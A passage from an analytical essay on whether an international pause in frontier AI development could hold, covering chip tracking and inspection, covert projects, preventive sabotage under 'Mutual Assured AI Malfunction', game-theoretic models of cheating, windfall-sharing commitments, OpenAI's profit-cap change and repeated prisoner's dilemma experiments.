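*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell the chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that the pause itself would probably work by confirming that the declared chips run only existing models. Draft treaty language from other researchers also begins with finding existing chips and monitoring them.

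The AI Futures Project thinks this process could account for 98.5% of chips. Its more detailed estimate is for a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes the estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The post says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

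*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced through current records to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. A single hidden site could contain at most roughly the same number.

### Looking inside data centres and for hidden ones

Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, predicts that checking totals, such as the computing power used to train a model or the split between training and use, won't be enough. It proposes monitoring equipment that fits existing data centres and reveals only what the parties have agreed to disclose. Confidential data would never leave the building,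 even in encrypted form.

That equipment isn't ready. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks verifying compliance with data-centre rules could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One such scheme would need special-purpose hardware in each data centre and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate of one to two years for the technology. A government that waited to fund this work until the threshold looked close might therefore get the equipment too late.

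Hidden data centres leave other traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed even 10 megawatts. Analysts could look for unexplained demand on the power grid, but a state might generate the power itself. Signs of underground construction don't show what the site is for. Smaller sites are harder to find, but *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, even if no one could rule it out with full confidence.

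People may be the best source of information about a large secret project, which needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors among the methods that could be ready within a year. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers needs no new hardware, although it would probably work better in some countries than in others.

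These estimates concern how much could stay hidden, but the timing test depends on how long it would stay hidden. Gan's model suggests how quick detection would need to be. Suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies together would discover a secret programme after 12 months on average. The chance of discovery within a 12-month window would then be 63%, well above the 32% needed for deterrence. Within the 5.7-month window that remains after two years, it would be 38%. Against a follower with the leader's computing power, it would be about 31% at the start, which is slightly too low. Ordinary espionage might therefore be enough to deter a weaker rival for a while, if a government accepts deterrence this weak.

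### Why software is harder to see

Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, which let developers get more capability out of the same chips. Algorithms are harder to detect than chips because they have no power supply or sales record to trace. Researchers can work on one at a small scale, and the result may be short enough for one person to remember. It can also spread from a lawful project to a secret one without anyone moving hardware.

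Better software also weakens limits on hardware. Suppose a secret project has 1.5% of the world's chips, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. In a little under four years, the project could do as much with those chips as all the world's chips could do at the start. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once modest academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, an agreement that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. This problem would grow near the self-improvement threshold, where AI systems could write much of the new software.

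Plan A responds by limiting algorithms strictly while letting the supply of monitored chips grow. A secret project can copy an algorithm but not chips, so it falls further behind in computing power as the lawful supply grows. But a country could also break the agreement openly. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the additional chips "dry tinder", because a government that abandoned the agreement could quickly switch them to developing more powerful AI. Gan's clock runs for the same reason. Capping the number of chips would slow it, but would also leave a hidden stockpile larger relative to the lawful supply.

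### Months or decades

The AI Futures Project's estimate of breakout time looks much longer than Gan's. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Gan's follower needs a year, although its research is no faster than it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

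The two figures measure different things. Gan's follower only has to close a six-month gap, and most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas. The hidden project in Plan A has to reach a decisive advantage. Negotiators would have to decide which outcome they want to prevent. If overtaking a rival is enough to threaten it, inspectors have months to find a secret programme. They may have years if only an intelligence explosion is decisive, which gives even slow methods such as whistleblowing time to work.

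*Additional research for Plan A* argues that secret projects are much more worrying if an agreement begins deep into an intelligence explosion, because a defector would then have more capable AI from the start. It says that beginning a year before AI automates machine-learning engineering looks good, and that beginning earlier looks better. This supports the claim that restraint gets harder near the threshold, and suggests that part of the remedy is to begin monitoring well before anyone needs to pause.

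### From discovery to response

Discovering a violation helps only if a government acts on it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification doesn't remove the need for trust. The parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and each would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

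Gan's model covers part of this objection, because its countries comply only while a monitored pause is worth more to them than a race. But Gan also assumes that every discovery is true and public, and that restarting fully restores the country's position. Real evidence could be ambiguous, and an accused state would probably deny it. A government might want to confirm a report before restarting its own programme, imposing sanctions or considering force, and each of these takes time to organise. In Gan's example, a two-month response time would end cooperation eight months earlier.

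## Sabotage and preventive attack

A country that discovers a breakout can also attack the project. A preventive attack is sabotage or force that aims to stop a rival before it gains a decisive position. When both countries think a joint race would be disastrous, threatening to attack may be more credible than threatening to restart development, because restarting adds to the danger and disabling the rival's project doesn't. But a government that can attack a rival for cheating can also attack one that is complying, and it has more reason to do so as the self-improvement threshold gets closer.

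### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight, since war is costly and some deal should usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal can fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many of these failures.

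Suppose two states share something worth 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it and would lose 2 from the fighting whoever won, so war is worth 3 to each. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, after which it could leave the other with 1. It would promise the other 4 to avoid a war, and both would be better off if it kept that promise. But once it has the advantage, nothing forces it to hand over more than 1. The other state knows this, so it attacks now, because war is worth 3 to it and waiting is worth only 1.

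Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. They say Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and considers it especially plausible if the leader can't credibly commit to not dominating others.

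*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts formal models by Fearon and Powell. State B doesn't know whether State A would abuse a decisive advantage. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then either attacks or waits. If B waits, A decides whether to exploit its advantage, and its payoff from doing so depends on what kind of state it is and on the signal it sent. B would learn very little from a bare promise of restraint, because a state bent on domination would make the same promise. Promises to share the gains have the same problem. A signal is more convincing if it lowers A's payoff from later domination.

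### When an attack pays

Let s be the attack's chance of success, p the chance that the rival's project proves decisive, H the loss if it does, and K the cost of attacking. An attack pays when

s × p × H > K

The left side is the expected loss that the attack prevents. If s is 0.5, H is 10 and K is 2, an attack pays once p exceeds 40%. Other values give very different answers:

| Situation | s | H | K | Attack pays if p exceeds |
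|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| Cheap, deniable sabotage that seldom works | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Losing the race is half as bad | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| The rival has protected its project well | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Never |
| Open attack that risks a major war | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Never |

The formula assumes that a successful attack removes the threat for good. If the attack only delays the project, and half the danger later returns, p must exceed 80% in the basic example.

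The chance p that a rival's project proves decisive rises as the project nears the threshold, because fewer things can still go wrong. Suppose the project has four obstacles left and a 70% chance of getting past each one, so p is 24%. Once the rival has cleared two of them, p is 49% and an attack becomes worthwhile, even though the rival has done nothing more hostile than before.

Waiting has some value because the government may learn that the project isn't decisive. Suppose p is 50% today and the government will know for certain in a year, before the project is finished. Attacking now is worth 0.5, while waiting and attacking only if the project turns out to be decisive is worth 1.5. But if the rival will use the year to protect its project, and this will reduce an attack's chance of success to below 30%, attacking now is better. A government that expects an attack to become harder can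 therefore be led to attack on weaker evidence than it would like.

### Fear of being attacked first

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described another source of pressure, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

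This fear can make an attack worthwhile when the rival's project alone would not justify one. In the basic example with p at 30%, an attack prevents an expected loss of 1.5 but imposes a loss of 2 on the attacker. Suppose the rival might also attack, inflicting a loss of 6 on the victim, and that a successful first strike would prevent this. Striking first is then worthwhile if the chance of the rival attacking is above about 17%. With p at 39%, a 2% chance is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's preparations give the other more reason to suspect an attack.

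In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon sees less danger in a planned nuclear first strike than in a crisis or the first days of a war, when each side could become afraid of waiting. He doubts that many leaders would ever think a planned strike worth the risk.

He also thinks p is low. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to either destroy its weapons before it could use them or build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying them would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance, and the threatened state could respond by making its forces harder to find or stop. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, artificial general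 intelligence would give its owner much less power over another nuclear state than the people calling for a race suppose, and there would be little reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon and think a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon is more convincing about a lead of a few months, because armed forces take time to build and rivals can respond. A long lead is harder to judge, because no one has yet seen the systems involved.

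Predicting an attack, though, requires the attacker's own estimate of p. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that decision-makers' beliefs about an approaching breakthrough affect stability more than the actual rate of progress does. He adds that China's leaders might prefer not to attack and instead let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use.

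The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the ambiguous one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states know least about each other's progress. She concludes that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, a pause that begins close to the threshold could prolong the danger by holding the parties in that ambiguous period for years. The pause agreement would therefore have to provide the transparency that Kreps expects from the race.

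### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published "Superintelligence Strategy". The paper predicts that great powers will act to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, and will disable the rival's project if they have to. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

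Escalation begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage that degrades the training of a new model. Physical attacks on data centres are among the most severe steps. Each step is also a warning, because a state that suffers a minor disruption learns that its rival is alarmed and able to do worse, and both still have time to negotiate.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They infer that MAIM doesn't need to satisfy the conditions for nuclear deterrence, and that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't prove who did it.

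The case for MAIM as a stabilising force starts from the view that states would be tempted to attack anyway and that, without preparation, they would do so in a panic and with poor information. Under the proposal, states would agree on the steps of escalation, discuss which activities would provoke them, avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and let rivals inspect their projects. The proposal's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, which is at the far end of the range in which the self-improvement threshold lies.

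The threat of sabotage may still fail to deter cheating. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, objected in 2025 that a state which gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to an attack, so it might as well try. The worked model from earlier sections supports this objection. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.5 and a joint pause is worth 0. If sabotage only returned a cheating state to the pause, cheating would still be worth 0.25 with a 50% chance of sabotage. It would be worth more than the pause at any chance below 100%.

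Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less alarming methods. In the example, protection that reduced its payoff by more than 0.25 would make cheating a loss. A pause agreement makes MAIM a stronger deterrent, because a caught cheat would also lose its rival's restraint. If discovery led to a joint race, worth −0.45, a 53% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter cheating.

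### Red lines and visibility

The RAND analysts' other main objection is that a rival's progress offers no obvious moment to attack. It may be hard to tell when research has become fully autonomous, since even reviewers with inside access to Anthropic disagreed about a less demanding threshold. Waiting for full autonomy might also be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the critic David Abecassis warned that AI systems might go from there to superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines with more room for error.

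They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't defined how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Mueller sees a similar benefit in vagueness, because an opponent can safely go up to a precise line. That reasoning suits deterrence without an agreement, but the parties to a pause need to know what they are allowed to do. A vague rule would give each party an excuse to cheat or attack.

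Poor visibility is more damaging. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, since rivals' progress would be just as hard to observe without MAIM.

A simple game shows why the threat of attack depends so much on whether cheating is visible. Suppose a state gains by cheating only if no attack follows, and a cheater's project would prove decisive 60% of the time, with the other values as in the basic example. If a government can see whether its rival is cheating, it gains by attacking a cheater, so the rival complies and no attack takes place. If it can't see this, it gains by attacking only when it thinks cheating is more than 67% likely. It can't settle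 on never attacking, because the rival would then cheat, or on always attacking, because the rival would then comply, leaving nothing to attack. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The rival cheats two-thirds of the time, so a third of the attacks hit a state that was keeping its promise.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium. That claim is too strong, because even the game with hidden cheating has an equilibrium. However, that equilibrium would be a very poor basis for a pause.

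### Dispersed projects and escalation

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think modern AI development is quite vulnerable, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, most companies' security is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Mazarr has in mind destroying a country's whole AI industry, which would be far harder than what Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, delaying its most advanced project by some months. Such a delay might rescue a pause if the parties used it to negotiate, but it wouldn't permanently stop a determined rival.

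Better security has mixed effects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that the threat of sabotage works only if projects are secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. Companies are unlikely to reach this level of security by accident. If they become secure enough to stop covert sabotage, a worried rival can only accept the project or attack it openly, which is much more likely to start a war.

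Mueller points out that a low chance of success does little to discourage an attack that requires almost no resources, and that retaliation is hard to threaten when the attacker expects to stay hidden. Under the formula, governments might then sabotage each other at low values of p, well before either had reason to fear defeat. The victim could mistake a small disruption for the start of a larger attack.

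Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level in AI, and make their societies and data centres better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and defences against fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

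Neither proposal calls for a pause. Frelinger and Mueller expressly don't try to restrict the pace of progress, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. Resilience makes a surprise attack less attractive, which would help a pause survive a crisis, but it would also protect a state that cheated. A pause between two well-protected states would therefore have to rely more on early detection, penalties and the ability to restart development.

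Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single step brings domination. If he is right, p may never rise sharply, and the pressure to attack is weaker than MAIM assumes. He concedes that one clear threshold would change this. Rapid self-improvement is the most likely such threshold, so his argument is weakest in the situation that a pause is meant to prevent.

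### When the threat supports an agreement

An agreement can provide much of what MAIM lacks by defining violations in advance and giving inspectors access, so that governments don't have to guess. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage treats security threats as a possible last resort against states that violate well-defined standards. He attributes the danger of pre-emptive strikes partly to the absence of such standards. Several countries acting together could also show more easily than a single rival that they were enforcing a rule.

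Root offers some formal support for pursuing an agreement. He finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, to his game of mutual sabotage could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how the threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Compliance also has to protect a state from attack. If a government thinks its rival will strike whenever p gets high enough, even if the government has followed the rules, it gains no safety by complying and may as well build in secret. The parties would therefore have to make an attack on a compliant state as serious a violation as a secret training run. Inspections can also reveal targets as well as cheating, since a state that registers its chips and data centres tells its rival where they are.

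The threat of sabotage is an exception to the claim that restraint is hardest to keep near the threshold, at least when cheating is easy to see. While p is below 40% in the basic example, a government would lose by attacking even a proven cheat, so its threat isn't credible. As the threshold gets closer, p rises and the threat becomes credible, so it can do more to deter cheating. When cheating is hard to see, the rise in p also makes a mistaken attack more likely, and fear of one gives each side another reason to strike first. A pause that relied on sabotage would therefore need inspections in place while p was still low, when neither side had much reason to attack.

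## Sharing the gains in advance

Agreeing in advance to share the gains would make cheating on a pause less rewarding, whereas sabotage would penalize it. Whoever won the race would owe part of the gains to whoever lost, so each party would have less to gain by cheating and less to lose if its rival cheated.

### What a transfer does to the game

In the worked model (winning 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9), the temptation to cheat disappears at a 10% risk. Suppose the winner must transfer an amount t to the loser. The winner keeps 1 − t, and the switching point between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt becomes

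q = (1 − t) / (1 − t + 9)

A transfer of 0.5 lowers it from 10% to about 5.3%. A risk of 8% lies between the two, so the transfer changes the game:

| At a risk of 8% | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.64 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Transfer of 0.5 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.18 | Stag hunt |

The transfer turns a party's gain of 0.20 from racing while its rival pauses into a loss of 0.26. The value of a joint race stays the same, because each party is as likely to pay as to receive. Each party should still pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 64% likely to do so. At a risk of 20%, where the game is a stag hunt even without the transfer, the transfer lowers this threshold from 44% to 22%.

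The lower the risk, the more the winner has to share to remove the incentive to break the pause. The transfer needed is about 0.53 at a 5% risk and 0.91 at a 1% risk, which leaves the winner and the loser almost level.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show a similar effect between states. If the winner's advantage is 1, two evenly matched states with low uncertainty can sustain a joint pause only when a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the advantage falls to 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8 times.

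All of this assumes that the winner pays. The loser's payoff improves only if it receives the money, and cheating becomes less tempting only if a party that cheats expects to have to pay. A party willing to break a pause agreement might also break a promise to share. If it expects to get away with both, cheating is worth 0.20 again.

### The Windfall Clause

A Windfall Clause is a binding commitment by an AI company to give away part of any extreme profits, made before the company has a serious prospect of earning them. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. In their illustration, a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. They found no company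 in history that had reached the 20% bracket. No AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

These rates are too low to change the incentives much. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, a little under 2% of projected world output, would owe $488 billion, or about 10% of that profit. In the worked model, a transfer of 0.1 lowers the switching point only from 10% to 9.1%. A company would give away 44% of its profits only if they equaled half of world output.

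The money would also go to good causes, not to the losing company. The Clause's main aims are to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. International benefit-sharing would direct the money to other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists avoiding a wider divide between leading and lagging nations as one aim of sharing AI profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues suggest in an earlier paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (2019), that such sharing could make international competition less hostile. But a fund for poor countries would do little to reassure a rival power that it could safely pause. Neither the United States nor China has bound itself to share the gains with the other.

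*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests a stronger pledge in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Firms promise a share of the prize to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if all of them sign. Each firm then cares less about winning and takes more precautions. If two firms with an enmity of 0.5 (a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster) know each other's capabilities, pledging the whole prize cuts the risk of disaster from 23% to zero. Both expect to gain if they value donated money at least 58% as much as money they keep. With five firms and an enmity of 1, the risk without a pledge is 67%, and the firms need to value donated money only 7% as much as money they keep.

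A sharing agreement therefore becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, which counts against the claim that restraint is hardest to keep near the threshold. Bova and colleagues add that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Under their formulas, though, a leader that had pledged the whole prize could often want to withdraw. If both firms value donations at 60% of money kept, the leader does better without the pledge whenever its lead would allow it a safety level above 60% anyway, which happens about 72% of the time. The leader might accept a smaller pledge, but the firms would then have to renegotiate just as it discovered how strong its position was.

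Signing also becomes more expensive as large AI profits become more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of the Clause at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060, and at about $32 billion for a company with a 50% chance. Their 2020 report therefore calls the project time-sensitive. Whether the danger or the cost matters more to a company depends on whether its rivals also sign, because a company that signs alone bears the cost without getting the safety benefit.

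### Shares in a rival

Rivals could also share the gains by owning parts of each other. In the worked model, if two companies each own 25% of the other, the winner gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 and the loser gets −0.5, the same as if the winner paid the loser 0.5. If each owns half of the other, both get 0 whoever wins, so neither cares which one does.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for rival AI developers to share their gains in advance. Competition law is one obstacle, since regulators distrust cross-holdings precisely because they weaken competition. One-way holdings do exist. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which also builds its own models, has a 27% stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion and access to its technology through 2032. Microsoft would therefore lose less if OpenAI won, but the arrangement wouldn't help OpenAI if Microsoft won.

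Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes much wider ownership of the companies developing AGI. One or more companies would develop it under rules set by a government and would encourage people around the world to buy shares. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* says that foreign governments could buy shares too, and that the model relies on property rights, which are better tested than a newly designed institution. Bostrom calls the present system an imperfect and partial version of the model and says he does not have very high conviction in his proposal.

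Foreign shareholders depend on the country where the company is based to let them collect their returns. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a government that expected a confrontation with the United States would not rely on dividends from an American company.

A share in income also gives its owner no say in how the winner uses the technology. The Windfall Clause leaves control with the company, and any shares the company paid out would carry no votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes joint control through a project modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. No such project exists, but the proposed one would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

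### Who can make the winner pay?

A promise to share faces the commitment problem, because the party that owes the money is strongest when the payment falls due. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company rich enough to owe a windfall could defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. The defences they suggest include giving whoever distributes the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. The 2019 paper concedes that the Clause probably can't stop deliberate violations on its own.

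A company might be able to profit from breaking its promise without overpowering the courts. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, argues that breaking the contract would usually be cheaper than keeping it. A company that owed $488 billion and had a 50% chance of losing in court would expect to pay $244 billion plus legal fees. If it broke the contract before the profits arrived, a judge might consider them too speculative and award very little. It could also sell its technology early to a buyer that had never signed the contract, and a court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The author recommends promising a unique class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that has no substitute.

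Taxes are harder to escape, but they mostly benefit the taxing country's own citizens. No court could compel a state with a decisive advantage to pay other states. A losing state that still had nuclear weapons might be able to insist on payment, but then the winner's advantage would not be fully decisive. Sharing is therefore easiest to enforce when the winner takes less than everything, which is also when it is least needed.

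### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their money, widely reported as 100 times for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the additional stake "significant" but doesn't give its size there.

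Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received all the profits above the cap, which are the profits at stake in a winner-take-all race. Under the new terms, it receives about a quarter of them, plus whatever the warrant adds. The warrant lasts 15 years, until 2040, long after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up the bulk of the profit interests in a company valued at well over $500 billion.

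OpenAI has said that in its early days it could not imagine needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. A cap on returns makes it harder to attract that much investment. OpenAI therefore dropped its promise to cap returns before any windfall existed, and it did not have to defy a court to do so. This supports the claim that commitments weaken as the prize gets closer, although the cap was never part of a pause agreement and included no promise to rivals.

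Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports, however, that the nonprofit kept control of the company's board and that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware led to safety commitments, including a nonprofit veto over new model releases. Public officials could still win concessions because OpenAI was not yet powerful enough to ignore them. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, says the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Shares the nonprofit already owns may be worth more than a larger claim that nobody could enforce later.

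### Paying before anyone wins

Paying in advance avoids having to collect from an all-powerful winner, but a leader that has made its rival an unconditional gift of 0.5 still gains as much from cheating as before. To deter cheating, the payment has to depend on compliance. At a risk of 8%, cheating gains a party 0.20, so a deposit of more than 0.20 would deter it if a cheater always lost the deposit. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of catching the cheater, the deposit would have to be more than 0.40. Regular payments to a follower can also deter cheating if they stop when it resumes development.

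Under joint custody, the parties could build a system together and divide the means of running it, so that neither could use it without the other's consent. Neither side would then need to wait for a payment. They would still have to make sure that nobody had a second copy and that the host country couldn't seize the site. These arrangements would have to be in place before anyone crossed the threshold.

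The gains might also be so large that the winner would lose little by sharing them. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a country. A winner that became 1,024 times richer would gain ten doublings. If it gave half of its wealth to a rival that started out equally rich, each would end up with about nine. The winner would have little reason to break its promise to share, and the loser would be about as well off as the winner.

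However, nine doublings are still a huge gain, so sharing would hardly make winning less attractive. Sharing would help a pause more if the parties expected to develop the technology together afterwards. A country that could get nine doublings by waiting would then gain at most one more by cheating, and would risk a catastrophe to get it.

### States that want position more than wealth

Some of the prize may be impossible to share. If a state values being more powerful than its rival, it can't give the rival part of that advantage without reducing it. Suppose this advantage makes up four fifths of the prize in the worked model. Even if the winner gives the rival the entire remaining fifth, the switching point falls only to 8.2%, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 8%. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the winner's advantage also includes hostility and the speed at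 which victory brings military power, and money might not change either of these.

The terms a state would accept depend on why it wants to be ahead of its rival. If it mainly fears domination, a veto over the rival's use of the system could give it most of what it wants, and a payment would matter less. If it wants to dominate, equal control would deny it what it was racing for.

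## Experiments and simulation games

The models in earlier sections assume that parties are self-interested and reason perfectly, and experiments can check whether people behave as those models predict. The simplest test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Backward induction predicts that both players will defect from the start, but many people cooperate for much of the game and stop shortly before the end.

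### Games with a known end

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one with more than 200 students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 matches, each against a randomly chosen partner, and knew whether a match would last four rounds or eight. In every round, the players earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. In an "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In a "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

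The trust column in the table assumes that a player's partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. It shows how confident the player must be that the partner plays grim trigger for cooperation to be worth trying.

| Version | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
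| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

After some practice, almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version. Cooperation in the first round depended heavily on how much trust it required. The two middle versions required the same trust, and students cooperated about equally often in them, although one was twice as long as the other. Embrey and colleagues conclude that a longer game helps mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable, rather than because people find it harder to reason backwards through more rounds.

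In the four-round versions, cooperation dropped quickly after the first round. In the eight-round versions, it lasted about six rounds in the early matches and four or five in the later ones. With practice, most students came to follow a threshold rule, cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on. The thresholds then moved earlier, as the theory of unravelling predicts, but slowly. In the easy eight-round version, the most common round for cooperation to break down (excluding the first) became earlier by only one round for every ten matches.

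Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 matches to see what would happen with more practice. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, but by the thousandth match cooperation had fallen to 20% in the fourth round, 9% in the fifth and 1% in the last. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%.

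The same formula for trust suggests how a pause could become harder to keep as the rounds run out. With the easy payoffs, a player needs to be 19% sure of its partner with eight rounds left, 41% with four, 59% with three and completely sure with two. This supports the claim that restraint is hardest near the threshold, provided the parties expect to face a prisoner's dilemma until the end.

Other experiments that Embrey and colleagues review have changed the conditions:

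- **Reaction time.** Friedman and Oprea (2012) let some players change their choice at any moment instead of once a round, and cooperation rose dramatically. This fits the models of detection lag, in which a cheat gains little if its rival can respond quickly.
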